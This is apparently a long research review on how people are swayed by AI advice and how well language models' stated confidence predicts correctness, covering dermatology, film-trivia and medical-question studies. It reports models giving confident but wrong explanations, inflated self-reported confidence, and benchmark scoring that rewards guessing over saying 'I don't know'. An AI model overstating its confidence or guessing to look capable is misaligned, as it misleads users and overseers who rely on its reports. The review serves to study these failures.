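GPT-4V wrote reasons for the diagnosis the classifier had already made instead of making its own, so its explanation was not evidence that a second system agreed.

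AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The gain depended heavily on whether the AI was right, and both the gain and the loss were largest with written explanations. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
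| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Psychologists call this pattern automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's recommendations even when other evidence points against them. The plain version also misled people, even though it displayed a confidence level. The classifier may have been too confident when it was wrong, or people may have ignored the confidence level.

The overall gain came from the high accuracy of the AI. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, the expected change in accuracy with written explanations is

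$$13.4a - 21.1(1-a).$$

If the AI is right on 10 of 12 photographs, this gives a gain of 7.7 points, as in the table. The gain falls to zero when the AI is 61% accurate, and below that its help does more harm than good. This assumes that people would follow a less accurate AI just as readily, which is plausible if they cannot tell that it is less accurate. On the expert-level open-ended questions in EPRI's electricity test, some of the top models scored above 61% and others below.

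It was reasonable for lay people to follow the AI. Someone who copied all 12 of its diagnoses would have got 83% right, more than the participants got with its help and far more than they got alone. The participants had difficulty telling the two wrong diagnoses from the ten right ones. A reader in that position needs the AI's self-assessments to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

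The explanations did little to help readers notice errors. Three dermatologists had scored them for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. When the AI was right, a poor written explanation still raised non-experts' accuracy by about 12 points more than a poor heat map did, and by about 9 points more than a poor set of similar photographs. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A generic explanation gives readers fewer specific statements to check against the photograph.

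In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation applied the standard warning signs for melanoma, which concern symmetry, colour and border. It included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person could look at the photograph and agree, but would need to know that harmless moles can also be irregular to see why this does not settle the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented signs of disease and more often relied on signs that were only partly present or hard to see. Checking each statement against the photograph would therefore have exposed few of the wrong diagnoses.

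Xu and colleagues suggest that a written explanation also changes what people see. If it mentions an "irregular border", readers may look for one and find it in an ambiguous outline. Viewers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs themselves, whereas a written explanation connects what they see to a conclusion.

Participants could not rely on their confidence in their own answers to catch errors either. With AI help, their confidence rose by only 1.5% on average, but when the AI was wrong, written explanations reduced how well their confidence matched their accuracy. According to Zewe, participants became more confident in their wrong answers.

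Most of the improvement was on ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so an overall gain of 6 points means that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point. The help mainly reduced false alarms and did little to stop people from overlooking a cancer.

These figures are for GPT-4V, a model from 2023, and the researchers note that their instructions to it may have encouraged a confident tone. The task was also simpler than a real decision about a mole, which would also depend on the person's age and whether the mole had changed. Newer models make fewer mistakes and would mislead people less often, but people would not necessarily notice the remaining mistakes more easily.

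### Physicians and medical students

In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians saw 12 photographs each and typed up to three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, which was much harder than choosing between two options. The photographs covered 34 skin conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and at least one of their diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time, these rates rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points, respectively.

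Wrong AI suggestions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, since a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and can compare the AI's reasons with medical training, while a lay person may form an opinion from those reasons. The lead author told Columbia DBMI that a less experienced user can come to treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

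The result is weaker evidence of resilience than it looks, because accuracy that starts at 11.5% cannot fall by 21 percentage points. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis anyway does not score lower for accepting a wrong suggestion. The physicians also made limited use of good advice, since their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases with help, when copying the AI would have raised that to about 79%. Some of their resistance to wrong suggestions may have been a general reluctance to put the AI's diagnosis first, which would protect them even from errors they did not recognise.

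To separate the effects of expertise and task difficulty, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more likely to be "deferential", the researchers' term for giving correct answers only when the AI was correct. The difference was about 7 percentage points after adjustment for other factors. This comparison is better evidence for the value of expertise because both groups did the same task. It suggests that medical students fall between lay people and physicians, but lay people did an easier task, so the study cannot put all three groups on one scale.

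The measure of deference is also flawed, because it will often count people with little skill as deferential even when they haven't deferred to the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong about two photographs. A participant who ignores it and has a 70% chance of being right about each photograph has a 9% chance of missing both (0.3 × 0.3). If the chance of being right is only 11.5%, the chance of missing both is 78%.

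The study also found that deferential lay people had been less accurate than the others before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may well be true, but their definition of deference would produce part of the gap by itself.

Written explanations raised the accuracy of physicians' first diagnosis by 17.7 points, the smallest gain of the four kinds of help. This was 8.1 points less than the gain from the plain diagnosis, though the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit remained when the AI was wrong. For lay people, explanations of wrong diagnoses made them worse at judging their own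 answers.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports an eye-tracking study in which explanations also made melanoma diagnosis more accurate. The value of an explanation thus depends on its design, the task and the reader's training. Even a bad explanation can be useful to trained readers, because they can check its reasons against their own knowledge and reject them.

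### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. In half of the conditions, called "human-first", participants made a diagnosis, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds. In the "AI-first" conditions, they saw the suggestion from the start, made a diagnosis, and then reconsidered their diagnosis with the suggestion hidden. Everyone therefore made two decisions about each photograph and had received the same information by the end.

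Seeing the AI's suggestion first made little difference to overall final accuracy for either lay people or physicians. However, the researchers report that when the suggestion was wrong, seeing it first led to worse outcomes in both groups. Both results can be true because the AI was right about most of the photographs, and deferring to it more helps in those cases.

The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average in the AI-first order, but this was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. The size of the effect in physicians is uncertain because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, leaving about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to three or four people. The direction fits what psychologists call anchoring, in which a first suggestion pulls later judgments towards itself.

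An independent first judgment is useful because people and the AI made different mistakes. The AI did better when the signs of a disease were subtle, and people did better when a case was atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected. People who see the AI's answer first may never form the judgment that would have contradicted it, so Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the software's.

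That advice is hard to follow with an ordinary chatbot. People usually ask an assistant because they have no answer yet, so they nearly always see its answer before forming their own. A non-expert could write down a guess before asking, but a guess about an unfamiliar drug interaction would be a weak check on the reply.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People who cannot judge an answer can also decline to accept it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when AI advice is available. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

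The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent them. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got the questions wrong almost every time. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, a drop in independent judgment can't be explained as efficient use of a reliable tool, as it could be if the advice were good.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The tool had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers that the model had written earlier. This time, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%.

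In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

| Experiment | "I don't know": no AI → AI | Correct: no AI → AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Advice on request, money | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
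| Advice on request, no money (repeat) | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Advice on request, money with reminders (repeat) | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Automatic advice, no money | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Automatic advice, money with reminders | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Across the three experiments, when no money was offered, accuracy was 27.5% for people without AI and 9.2% for people with it. On at least 18 of every 100 questions, therefore, people accepted a wrong suggestion in place of a correct answer they knew or would have guessed. This is unusual, since earlier research found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own opinion towards an adviser's.

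The confidence ratings help explain why participants stopped saying "I don't know". In the first of the experiments with money, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or money, average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of answers were correct. People in that condition were overconfident by only about 2 points, so they had a fairly accurate idea of how little they knew. With AI, average confidence was 75.9 and 10% of answers were correct, an overconfidence of 66 points.

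With equal gains and losses of 10 cents, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants who had both AI and financial incentives reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense by their own estimate. That estimate was wrong, and a penalty for wrong answers does little to discourage people who expect to be right.

Using AI was costly relative to the stakes. When the experiment was repeated with reminders, people without AI got 27% of the questions right, declined 41% and so got about 32% wrong. Over six questions, they would lose about 3 cents on average. People with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got about 76% wrong, so they would lose about 36 cents, whereas declining every question would have lost them nothing.

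Money did make people more careful. In the same experiment, they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3 without money, and got more answers right. None of the three experiments supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of money on saying "I don't know". Reminders of the stakes raised the share of "I don't know" answers by a few points, with or without AI, but most of the gap between the two groups remained. Earlier work on automation bias also found that people rely less on automated aids when someone holds them accountable for accuracy. People can evidently resist bad advice to some extent if they have a reason to try.

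Film trivia is not a specialist field, and real assistants are right far more often than Step 3.5 Flash was here. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. It is unclear whether people stop saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually correct. If they do, they will benefit on most questions but accept the assistant's errors on the rest. A patient asking about a rare disease is also less likely than a film viewer to have a half-remembered answer that conflicts with the assistant's.

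Marcoccia and colleagues suggest several reasons why an available answer has this effect. People may trust the AI, they may feel that it is easier to commit to an answer someone else has supplied, or a fluent reply may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make them pause. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to designers of assistants, because a warning about errors addresses misplaced trust directly but may come too late if a fluent reply has already removed the reader's doubt.

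## How a model arrives at a statement of confidence

When an assistant ends an answer with "I'm 95% sure", it produces the number 95 in the same way as any other word. The software does not look up how often similar answers were right. The meaning of the number therefore depends on training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents and becomes a base model. In post-training, or tuning, developers turn the base model into an assistant using example conversations and then, usually, rewards for good answers.

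### Pretraining

During pretraining, the model predicts each next token of a real document. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Suppose a model sees many questions with two possible answers. It gives its preferred answer a probability $q$ each time, and that answer is right in a share $f$ of cases. The average loss and its slope are

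$$L(q) = -f\ln q - (1-f)\ln(1-q), \qquad \frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-f}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is zero only at $q = f$, so the loss is lowest when the probability matches the share of right answers. If the model assigns a 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, its loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss. They then assumed that pretraining finds every such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible but unproven, so they tested its consequences.

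Because a model can word the same answer in several ways, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. More accurate base models were not better calibrated than less accurate ones, since an inaccurate model can still be calibrated if it spreads its probability over many answers.

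Base models lost this calibration in mathematics when they worked through a problem step by step. They were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples. The theory predicts this loss, because it expects calibration only when a model can predict the spread of its own final answers before it starts to write. A model that needs several steps to find an answer cannot do that. Many specialist questions, such as the one about the wing's lift, also need several steps.

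A calibrated model can still make false statements. If the training data doesn't include a person's birthday, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. If it writes a date anyway, that date is almost certainly wrong. The low probability would be a good warning, but the user sees only the date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves a lower limit on errors for arbitrary facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

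### Training for conversation

Training on example conversations uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should not harm calibration much. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose there are many questions that a model cannot tell apart, each with two possible answers, and the first answer is right for 60% of them. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. If the model gives the first answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is

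$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.$$

This is highest at $q = 1$, so training pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is right only 60% of the time.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes this argument for the most common forms of reinforcement learning and extends it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and widens the gap between their probabilities. One experiment used a small version of the open model Qwen3 that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Further training on example answers reduced its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven kinds of task as the tests, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

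Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern in three versions of the model Mistral 7B. The base version and the version trained on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO) was not.

The rewards can also favour confidence. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the models that learn to predict their ratings inherit this preference, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Automatic marking avoids this preference, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that simple right-or-wrong rewards often also harm calibration because they do not penalise guessing.

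Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the overall effect of tuning in six open models, each available in a base and a tuned version. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects, and took the token probability of each option as the model's confidence in it. They tested the tuned models twice, once with the plain text they had given the base models and once in chat format, which marks each message as the user's or the assistant's. The table shows the ECE:

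| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Tuning raised the average ECE by 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and another 1.1 with the chat format, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement at both steps. The increase in ECE varied widely between models and was smaller for the larger model in each family, so the results do not give a general figure for the effect of tuning.

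### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score however small the chance of being right.

They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", the abstention rule given earlier then makes answering worthwhile only above confidence $t$. Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers on a test of 100 questions and has a 25% chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those, it can expect to get 10 right and 30 wrong:

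| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it abstains on the 40 | Score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Under the usual scoring, a model that guesses gets a better result than one that answers "I don't know", so it looks more capable. In a review of ten widely used tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science) and SWE-bench (software repairs), nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score an honest "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts.

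The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that test scoring affects how models behave is less certain. Tests affect models indirectly, because developers choose training methods that raise test scores. The argument does not rest on an experiment that trained models under both scoring rules.

It also explains a failure to abstain better than it explains a false percentage. A model could guess on every question, add "I'm 25% sure" to its guesses and lose nothing, because an accuracy test does not score the stated percentage. Such a test therefore gives developers no reason to correct a percentage that is too high. The position paper *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out a related gap in standard training, which scores each response separately and so does not check whether what a model reports about itself matches its behaviour on other questions.

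### From a probability to a stated number

Pretraining calibrates a model's token probabilities, but this calibration does not carry over to a percentage the model writes about its own answer. When a training document contains "I'm 95% sure", the loss depends on how well the model predicted the "95", not on whether the writer was right. A base model therefore learns how people express confidence, and people are often overconfident.

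The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues fit this account. When they asked base models for a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39, compared with 0.06 for the same models' token probabilities. For tuned models in chat format, the figures were 0.61 and 0.22. The values for stated percentages are very high partly because the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, and three of the four were always wrong. A model that reported 90% for every option would have an ECE of 0.65.

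The chat format adds another distortion, which the researchers call "ownership bias". They gave models a question with one of its possible answers and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. In one version, the answer appeared in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it. In the other, the same answer appeared in the user's message. Models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own:

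| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), the token probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 |

The model's reasoning cannot explain this difference. The researchers put all four options into the assistant's message, including ones the model would not have chosen, so an answer's place in the conversation was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. The effect is also the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would make a model more confident in the user's answer.

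The size of the bias depended on the model. When models gave their confidence as a percentage, the bias was 35 points in Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, was 11 points more confident in its "own" answers when it gave percentages and 22 points more when it chose phrases. The bias also appeared with school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and open-ended versions of the MMLU questions, though it was usually smaller.

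This suggests that it could help to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for the model's confidence. On MMLU, doing so lowered the ECE by the amounts in the last column of the table. A user can do something similar by copying the question and answer into a new conversation and asking how likely the answer is to be correct.

Attributing the answers to the user reduces a model's overconfidence but leaves much of it in place. Only one of the four options per question was right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. The change also seems to correct the level of confidence more than it improves the model's ability to pick out errors. ECE and the Brier score can both improve when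 an overconfident model lowers all its confidence ratings, and the researchers saw little separation between confidence in right answers and in wrong ones.

### What the model's internal state contains

A model may have useful information about an answer that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked the tuned version of Gemma 3 4B 1,000 trivia questions. The model got 57% right but reported near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely better than chance, compared with 0.701 for the spread of its probabilities for the first token of the answer. A simple classifier that Cacioli trained on the model's internal state reached up to 0.837. Gemma 3 4B is a small model, but *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found a similar pattern in tuned models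 that wrote long scientific answers. They mostly chose from a few high scores whether or not the answer was right, though some reasoning models did slightly better.

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model automatically forms a confidence signal while it answers, stores it at the position just after the answer, and retrieves it when someone asks for a rating. Asking "How sure are you?" therefore does not appear to start a fresh check of the answer.

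This stored signal differs from the model's information about accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for directions in the model's internal state, meaning patterns of activity that rise and fall with some quantity. It found one for stated confidence and another for accuracy, almost at right angles to each other. The model's internal signal for stated confidence can therefore go from low to high while its signal for accuracy barely changes. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of internal components. Adjusting a few of these at run time substantially improved the model's calibration, which shows that they help cause the overconfidence.

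### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

If stated confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it may follow something else more closely. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether it reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. The experiment had two stages:

1. The model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence. The instructions did not mention that it would later have a chance to abstain.
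2. The model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to replace it with "I don't know".

Kumaran then measured how well the confidence from the first stage predicted two things, whether the answer was right and whether the model kept it. The difference is the decision–truth gap,

$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The first term is the chance that an answer the model later kept had higher confidence than one it later withdrew. The second is the usual AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. If the gap is positive, confidence is a better predictor of whether the model keeps an answer than of whether the answer is right.

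Four models that answer without lengthy reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, took two multiple-choice tests:

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for correctness | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, as a labelled level | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated, as a number from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

The median for numbers excludes Gemma 4 on one test because the model reported 100 for more than 98% of the questions. Across all the experiments, which also included four reasoning models and a second wording of the abstention instructions, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and indistinguishable from zero for token probability.

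A model's confidence may predict which answers it withdraws better than it predicts which are correct. This gap does not prove much by itself, because accurate confidence can also produce it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 90% confidence on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% on another 50, of which 30 are right. If it withdraws every answer below 75%, its confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, a gap of 0.30.

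To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for and tested what remained. For labelled levels, the remainder predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and test, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted little or nothing. When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

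This test assumes that token probability captures most of the model's evidence about the answer. If it missed much of that evidence, the part of stated confidence that token probability does not explain should have predicted correctness better than chance, but on the whole it did not.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 gave similar results. Kumaran recorded the model's internal states just after it answered, before it saw the instructions about abstaining, and trained simple classifiers on them. One classifier predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. The directions for the decision and for correctness were almost exactly at right angles, as were those for accuracy and stated confidence in the independent study above.

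The answers also fell into two distinct clusters along the decision direction. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of them, close to the 15.3% that the model later withdrew. At the last token of the question, before the model answered, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68, so most of the signal appeared while the model was producing its answer.

Kumaran also changed the internal state directly. Pushing it towards low stated confidence, after removing any overlap with token probability, made the model abstain more. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. This is evidence that the internal state affects abstention, but only in one model. In Gemma 3, stated confidence and token probability overlapped too much for the same experiment to separate them.

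Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer. It still contains some information about truth, since it separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, and every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But when an assistant that could have said "I don't know" answers and adds "I'm 95% sure", its decision to answer and its stated confidence come largely from the same internal state, so they are not two independent signs that the answer is right. The experiments do not show how this state arises in training, though Kumaran suggests that tuning may reward a suitable manner, including caution and abstention, without tying it closely to correctness.

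### When stated confidence is better calibrated

An influential earlier study seems to contradict these results. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared stated confidence with the models' own probabilities in five assistants of the time. The commercial assistants did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as an estimate. The table gives the calibration error of this estimate, followed by that of a percentage the model stated with a single answer:

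| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (school science) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

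Stated confidence was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The improvement was often larger when the researchers asked for several possible answers with a probability for each.

Both sets of findings can hold because Tian and colleagues mainly compared calibration, while Kumaran compared discrimination. Reinforcement learning can push all of a model's token probabilities close to 100% but leave those for right answers slightly higher than those for wrong ones. These probabilities are badly calibrated but still rank the answers well. A model that mostly states 80% or 90% may come closer to its true accuracy on average but rank its answers poorly.

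In one experiment, Llama 2's stated confidence was better calibrated on all three tests but worse at ranking answers on trivia and school science. Ranking was judged by how accurate the answers are when a user keeps only the most confident ones.

The results also depend on how confidence is measured. An estimate from ten repeated answers is coarse. If tuning has made a model give the same answer every time, the estimate is 100% whether the underlying probability is 97% or 99.99%. Tian and colleagues asked for confidence only in the answers a model proposed, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, which shows whether a model also rates wrong options highly. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) confirms that the choice of measurement can change which kind of confidence looks better, even for the same answers.

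Token probability also loses some of its advantage in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The working usually settles the answer before the model states it, so the probability of the answer's token is close to 100% even if the working was doubtful. In Kumaran's experiments, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons with reasoning models. Stated confidence still predicted the model's decision to abstain better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and test.

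## How well confidence predicts correctness in medicine and science

Even when a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how readily it commits to an answer, it can help a reader if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In specialist fields, the size of that difference depends on the model, the field and the design of the test.

### Calibration in 20 medical specialties

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on MedMCQA, a public collection of multiple-choice questions for medical undergraduates. They drew 100 questions at random from each of 20 specialties. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. In a second prompt, the researchers repeated the question with the model's answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely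 certain"), which they divided by 100 and treated as a probability.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Accuracy did not predict calibration well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 mini's calibration error was 50% larger. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, but its overconfidence put it fifth in calibration.

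A model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most its ECE, because overconfidence in some bins can offset underconfidence in others. Given these figures, average confidence was between 82.6% and 94.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, between 84.8% and 97.4% for GPT-5, and no higher than 98.4% for GPT-4o.

ECE is a poor measure of discrimination on questions as easy as these. A model that gave GPT-5's answers and always stated 91% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.03, half GPT-5's actual ECE, because GPT-5's accuracy was close to 91% in most specialties.

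Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. The average ECE of the six models was lowest for questions about skin, at 0.041, and highest for social and preventive medicine, at 0.141, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that skin diseases may be better represented in training data and that preventive medicine may have more debatable answers. They did not control for question difficulty, so they could not test either idea.

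Chance accounts for part of these scores. On a sample of 100 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model that always stated 90% confidence would typically have an accuracy about 2.4 points above or below 90%, for an ECE of 0.024. That is more than half the score for skin but only a sixth of the score for preventive medicine, so the weakness in preventive medicine is probably real, and an average over all 20 specialties would have hidden it.

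The confidence scale may have distorted the comparison between models. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right, but on this scale it should report 0. Models that interpreted the scale differently would get different expected calibration errors (ECEs) even if they were equally good at detecting their own errors.

### The dispute over metacognition in medical models

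In 2025, Griot and colleagues concluded in *Nature Communications* that language models lack the metacognition essential for reliable medical reasoning. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and evaluate one's own judgments. Their test, MetaMedQA, includes multiple-choice questions with the right answer missing from the options and questions that nobody could answer. Models that did well on ordinary medical questions often failed to recognise either kind.

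Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. Nazzal generated 45 descriptions of patients with cognitive problems and asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to choose between two diagnoses: probable Alzheimer-type decline and impairment caused by depression. The evidence ranged in five steps from strongly favouring one diagnosis to strongly favouring the other. At each step, some cases were clear, some contained conflicting signs and some lacked important information. Nazzal presented each case in three differently worded prompts, making 135 trials. The evidence was evenly balanced in 27 of these, so only 108 had a right answer.

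GPT-4.1 nano got 93.5% of the 108 items right with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident by 15 points. Its AUROC was 0.876. Its confidence rose with the strength of the evidence and fell by about 5 points when information was missing. Conflicting signs had no significant effect on its confidence after adjustment for the strength of the evidence.

All seven errors occurred in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's. The table compares these with the matching cases for depression, nine trials in each row:

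| Moderate evidence for | Information | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | Clear | 85.0% | 9 of 9 |
| Alzheimer's | Conflicting | 72.8% | 4 of 9 |
| Alzheimer's | Missing | 68.9% | 7 of 9 |
| Depression | Clear | 80.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Depression | Conflicting | 75.6% | 9 of 9 |
| Depression | Missing | 71.1% | 9 of 9 |

When signs of Alzheimer's and depression conflicted, the model tended to choose depression. It was overconfident by 28 points in the conflicting Alzheimer's cases but underconfident in every other group. The overall expected calibration error of 0.151 does not reveal this because it pools answers with similar confidence, which mixes these cases with many correct answers from other groups. A doctor who knew only that the model was usually underconfident would be most misled in these cases.

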